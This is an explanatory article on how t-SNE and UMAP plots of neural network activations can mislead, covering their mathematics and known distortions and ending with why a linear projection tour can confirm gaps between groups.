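# Checking UMAP and t-SNE plots of neural network activations with tours of linear projections

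## Background: activations, t-SNE, UMAP and tours

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, collect these lists for many inputs and look for structure, such as groups of inputs that the network treats alike. The lists are far too long to plot directly, so most researchers use t-SNE or UMAP, two algorithms that represent each list as a point in two dimensions and place similar lists close together. The resulting plots often show well-separated clusters. A tour is an older and simpler method that animates a sequence of two-dimensional projections of the data, each a linear function of the original numbers. Statisticians use tours to check whether the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot also exist in the original data, and researchers can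 do the same with neural network activations.

### Activation vectors and activation spaces

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) point out in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* that even a layer with image-shaped output, which has a width, a height and several channels, gives a vector once all its numbers are placed in a single row. If the vector has $p$ numbers, it is a point in a $p$-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. Recording the same layer for $n$ inputs gives a cloud of $n$ points, stored as a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns.

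Language models read text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce one vector per token at every layer, so a single page of text gives hundreds of points. The researcher has to decide whether to keep all of them or only some, such as the vector at the last token of each sentence, because these choices give different point clouds.

The size of $p$ varies widely. Li and his co-authors worked with small classifiers that sort images into ten classes. The last layer of such a classifier, the softmax layer, has $p = 10$. It outputs a positive number for each class, which serves as the network's confidence in that class, and the ten numbers add up to one. In the middle layers of a language model, $p$ is much larger. OLMo-2 7B, an open model that *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares with brain recordings, has 32 layers and vectors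 of 4,096 numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven open models whose vectors range from 1,600 numbers (GPT-2 XL) to 5,376 (Gemma 3 27B).

In the softmax layer each axis has a meaning: the third number is the confidence in the third class. In the middle of a language model a single number usually means nothing that a person could name. McCoy and his co-authors illustrate why this need not matter with a toy code for pairs of letters. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA becomes the vector [3, 1], which anyone can read. Stretch, rotate and shift the whole space and the lists of numbers become unreadable, yet the points still form the same regular grid in slanted form, and a later layer can easily undo the change. So it makes sense to study how the points lie relative to one another. The basic quantity for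 that is the full-space distance between two activation vectors, normally the Euclidean one,

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{p} (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2},$$

although some analysts prefer the angle between the vectors.

### Principal component analysis

The simplest way to get from $p$ dimensions to two is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and a PCA plot shows the first two. According to the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025), no other linear map to the same number of dimensions keeps more variance or reconstructs the data with less error. How much variance two components keep depends on the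 data. They kept 49.1% for already cleaned and condensed gene-activity measurements on 23,800 mouse brain cells, and 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger observe that the classes in the softmax layer vary by similar amounts, so the first two components are hardly a better choice than the third.

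### t-SNE

The best linear picture leaves out 93% of the variance. Placing the dots so that all the distances on the page match those in the full space also tends to fail. In high-dimensional data, most pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart, and thousands of points can't all be equally far apart on a flat page. When de Bodt and colleagues tried this method on the Wikipedia paragraphs, they got a fuzzy picture with no useful structure.

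t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on most distances and concentrates on neighbours. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by centring a Gaussian bell curve on each point $x_i$ and using it to turn distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

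The value $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of drawing point $j$ when drawing a random neighbour for point $i$, with close points much more likely to be drawn than distant ones. The probability of drawing $i$ as a neighbour of $j$ is generally different, so t-SNE combines the two into one number for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$. These numbers add up to one over all pairs.

The width $\sigma_i$ of the bell curve differs from point to point, and the user controls it through a setting called perplexity. The perplexity of point $i$ is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i$ is the entropy, in bits, of its neighbour probabilities. If a point's probabilities are spread evenly over 30 neighbours, its perplexity is 30, so the setting is roughly an effective number of neighbours. Typical values are between 5 and 50. The algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, so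 the curve is narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. A tight group and a loose group can therefore have almost the same probabilities.

The dots on the page, $y_1, \dots, y_n$, get similarities of their own:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

For distances on the page, t-SNE replaces the Gaussian with Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly (it has "heavy tails"). It does this because the page has less room than the data. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc on the page multiplies its area by four. Points at a moderate distance therefore have much less space on the page than in the data. The predecessor of t-SNE used a Gaussian for both, and the many small pulls between these points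 crowded the dots together in the middle. The heavy tail lets moderately distant points move much further out. For a similarity of one hundredth of the maximum, before normalising, two dots have to be about 2.1 units apart under the Gaussian and almost 10 units apart under the t-distribution.

It remains to make the $q_{ij}$ match the $p_{ij}$. t-SNE moves the dots so as to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

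$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The measure penalises placing close pairs far apart more than placing distant pairs close together. If a close pair has $p_{ij} = 0.01$ and its dots are so far apart that $q_{ij}$ is only 0.001, the pair adds about 0.023 to the sum. If the values are swapped, so that a distant pair sits too close together on the page, its term is about −0.002. This second error is still penalised indirectly, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to one, so a larger $q_{ij}$ for a distant pair leaves less for close ones.

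Following the slope of $C$ downhill amounts to simulating springs between the dots. Each pair attracts if $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$ and repels if $p_{ij}$ is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton started all the dots in a small random heap and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by four, which pulls groups into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can move past one another into a better arrangement. Because $C$ has many local minima, a different start can give a different layout (the final, fixed two-dimensional picture). They also ran PCA first and kept 30 components, so the "full-space" distances in their experiments were distances in a 30-dimensional summary.

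A layout made this way can preserve neighbourhoods very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied a variant for large datasets to images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, and then classified every digit by the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% in the original pixels and 5.13% in the two-dimensional layout, although the algorithm had never used the labels to place the points. This is good evidence about which digits are near each other, but it provides little information about the width of the gaps between groups.

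### UMAP

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) also works from neighbours but represents them as a graph, a network of points joined by weighted links. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) draw heavily on topology and category theory to justify the construction, but the computation itself is short.

For each point the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the setting `n_neighbors`. It notes the distance $\rho_i$ to the very nearest one and gives each link from $i$ to a neighbour $j$ the weight

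$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\ \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The nearest neighbour gets weight 1 however far away it is, and UMAP chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$ (about 3.9 for 15 neighbours). Points outside the $k$ nearest get weight 0. The two directions can give different weights, which UMAP merges by the rule $\mu_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$, so that weights of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9.

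On the page, the similarity of two dots is $\nu_{ij} = 1/(1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^{2b})$. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the second important setting, `min_dist`: UMAP fits them to a curve that stays at 1 up to that distance and then decays. The algorithm then, on paper, minimises the cross-entropy

$$\sum_{i<j} \left[ \mu_{ij} \log\frac{\mu_{ij}}{\nu_{ij}} + (1-\mu_{ij}) \log\frac{1-\mu_{ij}}{1-\nu_{ij}} \right].$$

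The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so UMAP samples pairs. It picks a link with a probability equal to its weight, pulls its two dots towards each other, and pushes one of them away from a few dots chosen at random.

A small `n_neighbors` shows fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large one shows broad structure and averages the detail away. `min_dist` controls how tightly dots can pack. McInnes and his co-authors call it an "essentially aesthetic parameter", so a cluster may look compact because of this setting rather than the data.

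*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) shows that the sampling shortcut changes the loss UMAP minimises on average. The pull keeps its intended strength, but the push on a pair of dots does not. Its weight should be $1 - \mu_{ij}$, which is close to 1 for nearly every pair, but is instead $(d_i + d_j)m/2n$, where $d_i$ is the sum of the weights at point $i$, $m$ is the number of random dots per link and $n$ is the number of points. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and $m = 5$, this is roughly 0.002. UMAP seems to work because of this weaker push. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that the loss as originally written repels too strongly in practice.

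Damrich and Hamprecht argue that with so little repulsion, the weights hardly matter, and the layout reflects little more than which points are linked. They tested this on gene-activity data from cells of the worm *C. elegans* by inverting the positive weights, making the strongest links the weakest and vice versa. The layout was much the same, "if not better" in their judgement.

de Bodt and colleagues place t-SNE and UMAP on a single spectrum between attraction and repulsion, with UMAP nearer the attractive end, where clusters are more compact. A method's position on this spectrum affects how many clusters a reader will count. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE split the topic of world countries into small clusters for individual countries.

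UMAP and t-SNE both use short distances and lose nearly all the long ones. Suppose a layer's activations form three groups, A, B and C, each about one unit across and each with more points than `n_neighbors`. B lies 10 units from A, and C lies 1,000 units from both. UMAP links each point only to members of its own group, so it would build the same graph if C were 20 units away. t-SNE assigns a probability to every pair, but with a bell curve one unit wide, a distance of 10 gives a factor of about $10^{-22}$, and a distance of 1,000 gives effectively zero. Neither method preserves the short distances as lengths, because both rescale them separately around each point. PCA takes every distance into account, with the long ones dominating, but discards the part of each distance that lies outside its two chosen directions.

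### Tours

A PCA plot is one linear projection, a flat shadow of the data. A tour shows a long series of them. To make a single projection, take a matrix $A$ with $p$ rows and two columns, where each column has length one and the two are perpendicular to each other ($A^{\mathsf T}A = I_2$, in short, or "orthonormal"). The displayed position of an activation vector $x$ is then

$$y = A^{\mathsf T} x.$$

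For OLMo-2 7B, $A$ would contain 8,192 numbers, and each screen coordinate would be a weighted sum of all 4,096 activations. The same $A$ applies to every point, so adding or removing points doesn't move the other dots. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger stress that in t-SNE and UMAP, each dot's position depends on the whole dataset.

The software animates the plot by changing $A$ over time. It chooses a target plane, turns smoothly from the current plane to the target, then chooses another target and repeats. In the simplest case, the screen shows variable 1 on the horizontal axis and variable 2 on the vertical axis, and the target plane consists of variables 1 and 3. The horizontal axis can stay fixed while the vertical coordinate becomes $\cos\theta \cdot x_2 + \sin\theta \cdot x_3$, with $\theta$ increasing from 0 to 90 degrees. Every frame in between is a projection of the data.

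Moving between any two planes in $p$ dimensions takes at most two such rotations. Their angles $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, called the principal angles, come from a singular value decomposition of $A_1^{\mathsf T}A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the matrices of the two planes. *dtour* (2026), a tour program that runs in a web browser, uses $\sqrt{\tau_1^2 + \tau_2^2}$ as the distance between two views and sets the pace of its animation by that distance. Lee, Cook and colleagues (2021) write in *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization* that the path should run from plane to plane, regardless of the axes drawn in each. Otherwise the picture also rotates within the plane, which distracts the viewer and shows nothing new.

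A viewer can look for a pattern in a single frame, such as a gap, and also watch how the dots move. In *Picturing high dimensions*, Cook and Laa advise watching for dots that move together and differently from the rest, since shared movement over many views is a sign of a group.

Statisticians were already rotating data on screens in the early 1970s. The method in its present form goes back to Daniel Asimov, who published the grand tour in 1985. His algorithm produced the first continuous path through projections that, given enough time, comes as close as one likes to every possible view. In the terms of Weisstein, in *Grand Tour*, the path is dense in the set of all planes. Later researchers varied the choice of targets:

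- A grand tour picks its target planes at random, to give an overview.
- A guided tour searches for target planes that score high on some measure of interest, such as the separation between known classes. (*dtour* uses the name more loosely, for any path fixed in advance.)
- In a manual tour the user turns one variable into or out of the view by hand, to see whether a pattern depends on it.
- A little tour steps through pairs of the variables themselves; when the variables are principal components, *dtour* shows the first against the second, then the second against the third, and so on.

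Suppose a researcher records 5,000 activation vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, from a layer of a language model, and UMAP with ordinary settings shows three clusters separated by white space. UMAP builds its layout from lists of nearest neighbours, so it would leave white space around three groups that are far apart, but quite possibly also around groups that nearly touch. The plot therefore doesn't establish whether there are three clusters in the network's activation space. To investigate, the researcher can use a tour to view the original vectors from many directions.

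## What makes a two-dimensional view misleading

A layout misleads when a reader draws a conclusion from it that is false of the original points, so the same layout can be reliable for some purposes but not others. For example, it may correctly place neighboring points together but misrepresent how far apart two groups are.

Scientists often rely on the riskier readings. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite a dimension-reduction method, and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of the 71, 46 compared several clusters with one another, sometimes by the distance between them on the plot. Thirty-four gave a meaning to whole regions or directions of the plot, and only eight compared individual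 points. Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common but don't count it. The cluster comparisons in those 46 papers are not all errors, because PCA was by far the most common method in the sample, and a distance between clusters in a PCA plot is at least a true distance within one projection.

Readers take five main things from a layout: the number of groups, their sizes and densities, their relative positions, the gaps between them, and any paths or loops.

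### The number of groups

A two-dimensional plot can show a single group in the full space as two or more groups, which is a false split, or it can merge groups that are distinct in the full space.

False splits come mainly from the neighbour lists. If a group happens to have few points in its middle, few links cross the thin region, and the repulsion between unlinked dots pushes the two halves apart. A low `n_neighbors` or perplexity makes this more likely. t-SNE's opening phase of stronger attraction can also cause false splits. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) explains that this phase amounts to clustering the data, and that false clusters can form if the data are only weakly clustered and the phase runs too long.

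Groups can merge in a plot when some point is close to everything. In high-dimensional data most points are almost equally far apart, so a point at the overall mean is the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added a single point at the mean, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. They ran a similar test on 2,225 BBC news articles, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points roughly halved the layout's silhouette score, a measure of how well the articles separate by topic. They chose the added points to disrupt the plots, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident.

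Both errors can occur in the same data. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared cells from mouse embryos that had grown inside and outside the uterus. With one way of scaling the gene measurements, the two kinds of cell were well mixed in the full space, but UMAP made them look more separate. With another scaling, some populations did not mix at all in the full space, but UMAP showed them as well mixed.

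When a plot fails to show a group that the researcher expects, the cause may be the data, the neighbour graph or the placement of the dots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) uses known labels to distinguish these causes. It defines a point's precision as the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. A point's recall measures how many of the points with the same label it is linked to. If the links in the graph don't match the labels, no placement of the dots can be expected to show the group. If the links do match the labels and the group is still missing, the placement is at fault.

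A pattern that appears in every run of UMAP or t-SNE can still be spurious, even though both methods use random numbers. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. On an artificial dataset called circles-3D, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no groups, the layouts were almost identical every time and all showed the same spurious patches of high and low density. Every run uses the same points and therefore nearly the same neighbour lists, including any chance clumps. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence that a fresh sample would show the same patches. Nylund and colleagues propose disturbing the data before each run and then plotting each point at its median position across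 runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the overfitting with little effect on standard quality scores.

### The gaps between groups

A false gap is a separation in the layout that is absent or much smaller in the full space. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can produce exactly the same layout from strongly separated groups and from groups that barely differ.

The proof uses a simple property of the formula that turns distances into neighbour probabilities. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance $d^2$. Each exponential in the formula then shrinks by the same factor,

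$$e^{-(d^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2} = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_i^2},$$

and the factor cancels because it appears above and below the fraction line. The probabilities stay the same, and so does their entropy, which means that the algorithm chooses the same $\sigma_i$ as before. Everything after this step depends on the probabilities alone. To add such a constant to actual points, one can give every point an extra dimension of its own and move it a distance of $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it.

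Take two groups in which all distances are 1 within a group and 10 between groups. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances turns 1 into 100.00 and 10 into 100.50. The other group used to be ten times as far away as a point's own neighbours, and now it is half a percent further. t-SNE has no way of telling the two datasets apart. The silhouette score can. For each point it takes the average distance $a$ to the rest of its group and the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, and computes

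$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The dataset's score is the average of $s$ over all points. It is 1 for perfectly separated groups and 0 when there is no separation. In the example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.005.

The theorem generalizes this to any dataset that has a well-defined silhouette score $S$ and at least two points in each group. For every $\varepsilon$ greater than 0 and up to 1, another dataset has the score $\varepsilon S$ and the same t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. These layouts are all the arrangements in which the forces on the dots balance, including the best one. A corollary shows that, for two groups of equal size, a layout can have a perfect score of 1 while the score of the data is anything between 0 and 1.

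Bergam and colleagues also show how to construct such an "impostor" dataset. They compute the squared distances between all pairs of points, scale them down until the largest is $\varepsilon$, and add 1 to each squared distance between different points. They then recover coordinates with classical multidimensional scaling, a method that finds points with given distances. All squared distances between different points in the new dataset lie between 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$. When they applied this method to data from 2,638 blood cells with 50 measurements each, the resulting t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original.

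Several conditions limit what this means for activations. The impostor may need $n - 1$ dimensions, so for 5,000 points it may not fit into a layer with 4,096 numbers. The result is also exact only if t-SNE works on the distances directly. Many researchers run PCA first, which breaks the equality, although in tests on 1,000 points Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from data with very different degrees of separation. The property does not hold exactly for UMAP, but UMAP subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour from its distances to the others, which has a similar effect. Its plot of the impostor cells kept the clusters and changed only their positions. The impostor also keeps the order of all distances, so the layout is no worse a guide to which points are near each other.

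Ordinary noise can mislead t-SNE in much the same way as a dataset built to fool it. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the t-SNE plot hardly changed. They concede that this can be useful, since it lets t-SNE recover groups that noise would otherwise hide. Earlier proofs, which they cite, established that t-SNE separates round groups that are far enough apart. Data that meet those conditions will therefore produce a clustered plot, but readers can't safely infer from a clustered plot how strongly the data are clustered.

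### Sizes, densities and outliers

Because t-SNE and UMAP rescale distances around each point, a tight group and a loose one can take up equal areas on the page. The weights of the links between neighbours also hardly affect a t-SNE layout. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) gave equal weight to all links between a point and its 15 nearest neighbours and got almost the same layout of handwritten digits as with the usual graded weights. Chari and Pachter looked at sets of three to eight mouse cells in which the cells were all equally far apart. Some sets were compact and others were widely spread, but both kinds scattered across the UMAP layout in the same way.

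The most extreme case is a single remote point, which t-SNE can draw too close to the others. A point's neighbour probabilities in t-SNE add up to one however far away its neighbours are, so the attraction pulling it towards the other points never falls below a fixed minimum. Bergam and colleagues derive from this that, in any t-SNE layout with many points, the gap between one dot and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the group of other dots. In their experiments, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that diameter. They also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. For the same reason, a t-SNE plot of activations could hide inputs that a network processes in an unusual way.

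### Relative positions

At most three points on a flat page can be equally far from one another. Coda and colleagues generated 5,000 points in ten equidistant Gaussian groups, which is easy to do in ten dimensions. t-SNE placed some of the clusters in a ring around the others. No group in the data lies between any others, but the plot makes the inner clusters look as if they lie between the outer ones.

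A method that tries to keep the distances between groups can make the groups overlap. Coda and colleagues drew each group separately and then moved the drawings to match the original distances between groups. The clusters formed a ring with a radius of about 4.4, and each was about 7.3 across, so the ring had room for only roughly four of the ten and the clusters overlapped. A reader would merge the overlapping groups. To avoid the overlap, they had to double the distances between groups, which made the gaps too wide.

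Even when groups are not equidistant, t-SNE and UMAP may not show which ones are closer, though in principle they could. The pull between distant groups is negligible or zero, so the starting positions of the dots largely decide where the clusters end up. According to Coda and colleagues, the relative positions of t-SNE clusters are meaningless with a random start. Starting from a PCA plot may help. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types in several datasets by their nearness to each other, both in the full space and in the layout. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.4 or lower, and some were negative.

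### Paths, loops and the balance of forces

A UMAP or t-SNE plot can show a gap in a path that is continuous in the data, or a path that does not exist in the data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known faults of both methods.

A common test is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. An algorithm could unroll it into two dimensions without distortion, but Chari and Pachter found that UMAP never recovered the flat sheet. Depending on the number of neighbours, the sheet broke into separate islands. A tighter roll scrambled the neighbourhoods further, presumably because more links then jump from one turn of the roll to the next. No algorithm can flatten some surfaces, such as a sphere, without cutting or folding them. A cut sends neighbouring points to opposite edges of the picture, so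 a loop around the sphere may appear as an open path.

Chari and Pachter also tested plots with arrows between the dots, which biologists use to trace how cells develop. Changing UMAP's `n_neighbors` from 17 to 50 broke continuous relationships, turned arrows the wrong way or made new routes of development appear.

Whether a layout favours paths or clusters depends on the balance between attraction and repulsion. With $w_{ij} = 1/(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)$ for the closeness of two dots and $Z$ for the sum of all $w_{ij}$, the t-SNE gradient for dot $i$ is, up to a constant,

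$$\rho \sum_j p_{ij} w_{ij} (y_i - y_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{Z} \sum_j w_{ij}^2 (y_i - y_j).$$

The sum with $p_{ij}$ pulls neighbours together, and the other sum pushes all dots apart. Ordinary t-SNE raises the exaggeration factor $\rho$ only at the start and then sets it to 1. Böhm and colleagues held it at other values to the end and obtained a whole spectrum of layouts from the same 70,000 images of handwritten digits:

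| Exaggeration $\rho$ | Similar method | Layout of the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t-SNE | ten clusters with little white space |
| about 4 | UMAP | smaller clusters, much more white space; 4, 7 and 9 form one group, and 3, 5 and 8 another |
| about 30 | ForceAtlas2, a graph-drawing program | all clusters connected |
| towards infinity | Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method based on the neighbour graph | 4, 7 and 9 overlap completely |

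Strong repulsion shows separate clusters better and keeps more of the exact nearest neighbours, while strong attraction shows continuous structures better. The white space around a cluster therefore depends partly on $\rho$, which is not a property of the data. When a UMAP plot has wide gaps and a t-SNE plot of the same activations has narrow ones, the difference comes from the algorithms.

### Limits of any flat picture

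Perhaps a better algorithm could at least get all the neighbours right. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, show that for most conceivable neighbour graphs none can. They call a picture faithful if there is one threshold $r$ for the whole picture such that

- neighbours are always less than $r$ apart, and
- non-neighbours are always at least $\alpha r$ apart.

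With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover the neighbour graph exactly from the picture. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap between the two kinds of distance.

A two-dimensional plot cannot always preserve which points are neighbours. Suppose two points count as neighbours if they are at most 1 unit apart, and a central point has many neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. In two dimensions, it can have at most five such neighbours, because any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre. In 4,096 dimensions, it can have at least 4,096, with the central point at the origin and one neighbour 1 unit along each axis. These neighbours are about 1.41 units from one another, so no two of them are neighbours.

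Snoeck and colleagues measure dimension by how many balls of half the radius it takes to cover a ball: if $2^d$ are enough, the dimension is $d$. A flat page has dimension 3 on this scale, because seven half-size discs cover a disc. For $\alpha = 1$ and ordinary Euclidean distance, they prove that all but a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the graphs on $n$ points need a dimension of at least

$$\frac{n}{15} - \frac{1}{4},$$

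which is 66 for 1,000 points. If the picture may use any notion of distance whatever, and neighbours and non-neighbours may overlap, the required dimension still grows with the logarithm of $n$. Clear clusters are not enough to remove the problem either.

The theorem covers "almost all graphs" when every possible graph counts equally, and in a typical one each point is a neighbour of about half the others. Neighbour graphs from real data have far fewer links. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the theorem gives a much weaker bound. With 10,000 points, 16 neighbours each and $\alpha = 1$, the bound is only 1.6 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a flat picture, although the star argument often will. Real graphs are also easier to draw than random ones because two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours themselves. Snoeck and colleagues prove that,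 for nearly all graphs, a flat picture must get some neighbour relations wrong, but they leave open what fraction of neighbourhoods it can preserve.

How misleading a two-dimensional view of a layer is depends largely on the intrinsic dimension of the layer's activations. This is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the data, which can be smaller than the number of values in each vector. Each point on the Swiss roll, for example, has three coordinates, but the roll's intrinsic dimension is two. When the data spread in more directions around a point, that point can have more nearby neighbors that are far from one another, and a two-dimensional plot has room for only a few of these. The share of variance in a PCA plot does not measure intrinsic dimension, since the plot could capture very little of the variance of a strongly curved sheet whose intrinsic dimension is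 still two.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Analysts often attach a score to a layout. Two common ones, trustworthiness and continuity, compare each point's $k$ nearest neighbours on the page with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the full space. Let $U_i$ be the set of false neighbours of point $i$, which are among its nearest $k$ on the page but not in the full space, and let $r_{ij}$ be the rank of $j$ when all points are sorted by their full-space distance from $i$. For $k < n/2$, trustworthiness is

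$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_i} (r_{ij} - k).$$

Continuity counts the lost neighbours $V_i$, which are among the nearest $k$ in the full space but not on the page, and uses their rank $\hat r_{ij}$ on the page:

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V_i} (\hat r_{ij} - k).$$

Both are 1 for a perfect layout. Merging distinct groups lowers trustworthiness, since strangers become neighbours, and tearing a group apart lowers continuity.

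The drop can be tiny. If a plot splits a line of 1,000 evenly spaced points in the middle and moves the halves apart, only the seven points on each side of the cut lose any neighbours when $k = 14$. Continuity stays at 0.998 or above however wide the gap is, and trustworthiness is practically 1. Yet a reader would see two groups instead of one path.

The scores use only ranks, so they also cannot detect false gaps. The impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues keep the order of all distances, so a layout gets the same trustworthiness and continuity whether the groups in the data are far apart or almost touching. Moving whole clusters around the layout doesn't change the scores either, as long as each cluster has more than $k$ points and the clusters stay apart. A high score therefore supports very few conclusions beyond those about neighbours. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add that the scores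 depend on the choice of $k$ and are hard to interpret for a single layout.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists, who use t-SNE and UMAP to plot gene activity in individual cells, have argued sharply about these methods. Chari and Pachter consider the plots counterproductive even for exploring data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. They also trained a neural network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant matched the full space about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did on two measures, the distances between cell types and the spread within them.

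Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP by design do not preserve. They instead classified each cell by the types of its ten nearest neighbours in the plot. This was more than 90% accurate for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, against less than 62% for PCA and the elephant. However, only 15% to 40% of a cell's nearest neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots were truly among its nearest, so the two sides agree that most exact neighbours are lost. The neighbours that replace them are usually cells of the same type. The plots can therefore show cell types, but not which particular cells are most alike.

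The labels weaken this defence because the original studies produced them by clustering. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and for UMAP, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues responded with simulated cells of known type, and again t-SNE and UMAP separated the types while PCA and the elephant-shaped plot did not. The two groups still disagree about whether a two-dimensional plot predicts a cell's type as well as the full space does. Chari and Pachter found it consistently worse with 50 neighbours, while Lause and colleagues found it similar or better with ten, on partly different data.

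The silhouette scores of the cell types were much higher in the layouts than in the full space. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that noise blurs the full-space distances and that a plot may be better if it doesn't preserve them. That is plausible for real cell types, and the simulation supports it. But t-SNE would produce the same rise from an impostor dataset, in which the groups almost touch, so the rise alone doesn't show how distinct the types are. Lause and colleagues accept that layouts distort distances, and they advise against using layouts for further calculations. They recommend using them to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the high-dimensional data by other means.

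## What a linear projection can and cannot prove

A tour is one way to test such a hypothesis, because a linear projection can bring points closer together but can't move them further apart. If a tour shows a gap between two groups, they are therefore also separated in the original activations, whereas a t-SNE or UMAP plot can show gaps that the method created. Groups that overlap in a tour may well be separate in the original activations.

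### Why one view can confirm a gap

Take two activation vectors $x$ and $y$ and a view with the matrix $A$, whose columns are $a_1$ and $a_2$. Add more perpendicular vectors of length one, $a_3$ to $a_p$, until there is one for every dimension. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert x - y\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{2} \big(a_k^{\mathsf T}(x-y)\big)^2}_{\text{on the screen}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=3}^{p} \big(a_k^{\mathsf T}(x-y)\big)^2}_{\text{off the screen}}.$$

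The off-screen part can't be negative, so

$$\lVert A^{\mathsf T}x - A^{\mathsf T}y\rVert \le \lVert x - y\rVert .$$

An orthogonal projection never increases the distance between two points. This holds in every frame of a tour, including the frames between two target planes. So if every red dot is at least $g$ away from every blue dot in one view, every red point is at least $g$ away from every blue point in the full space.

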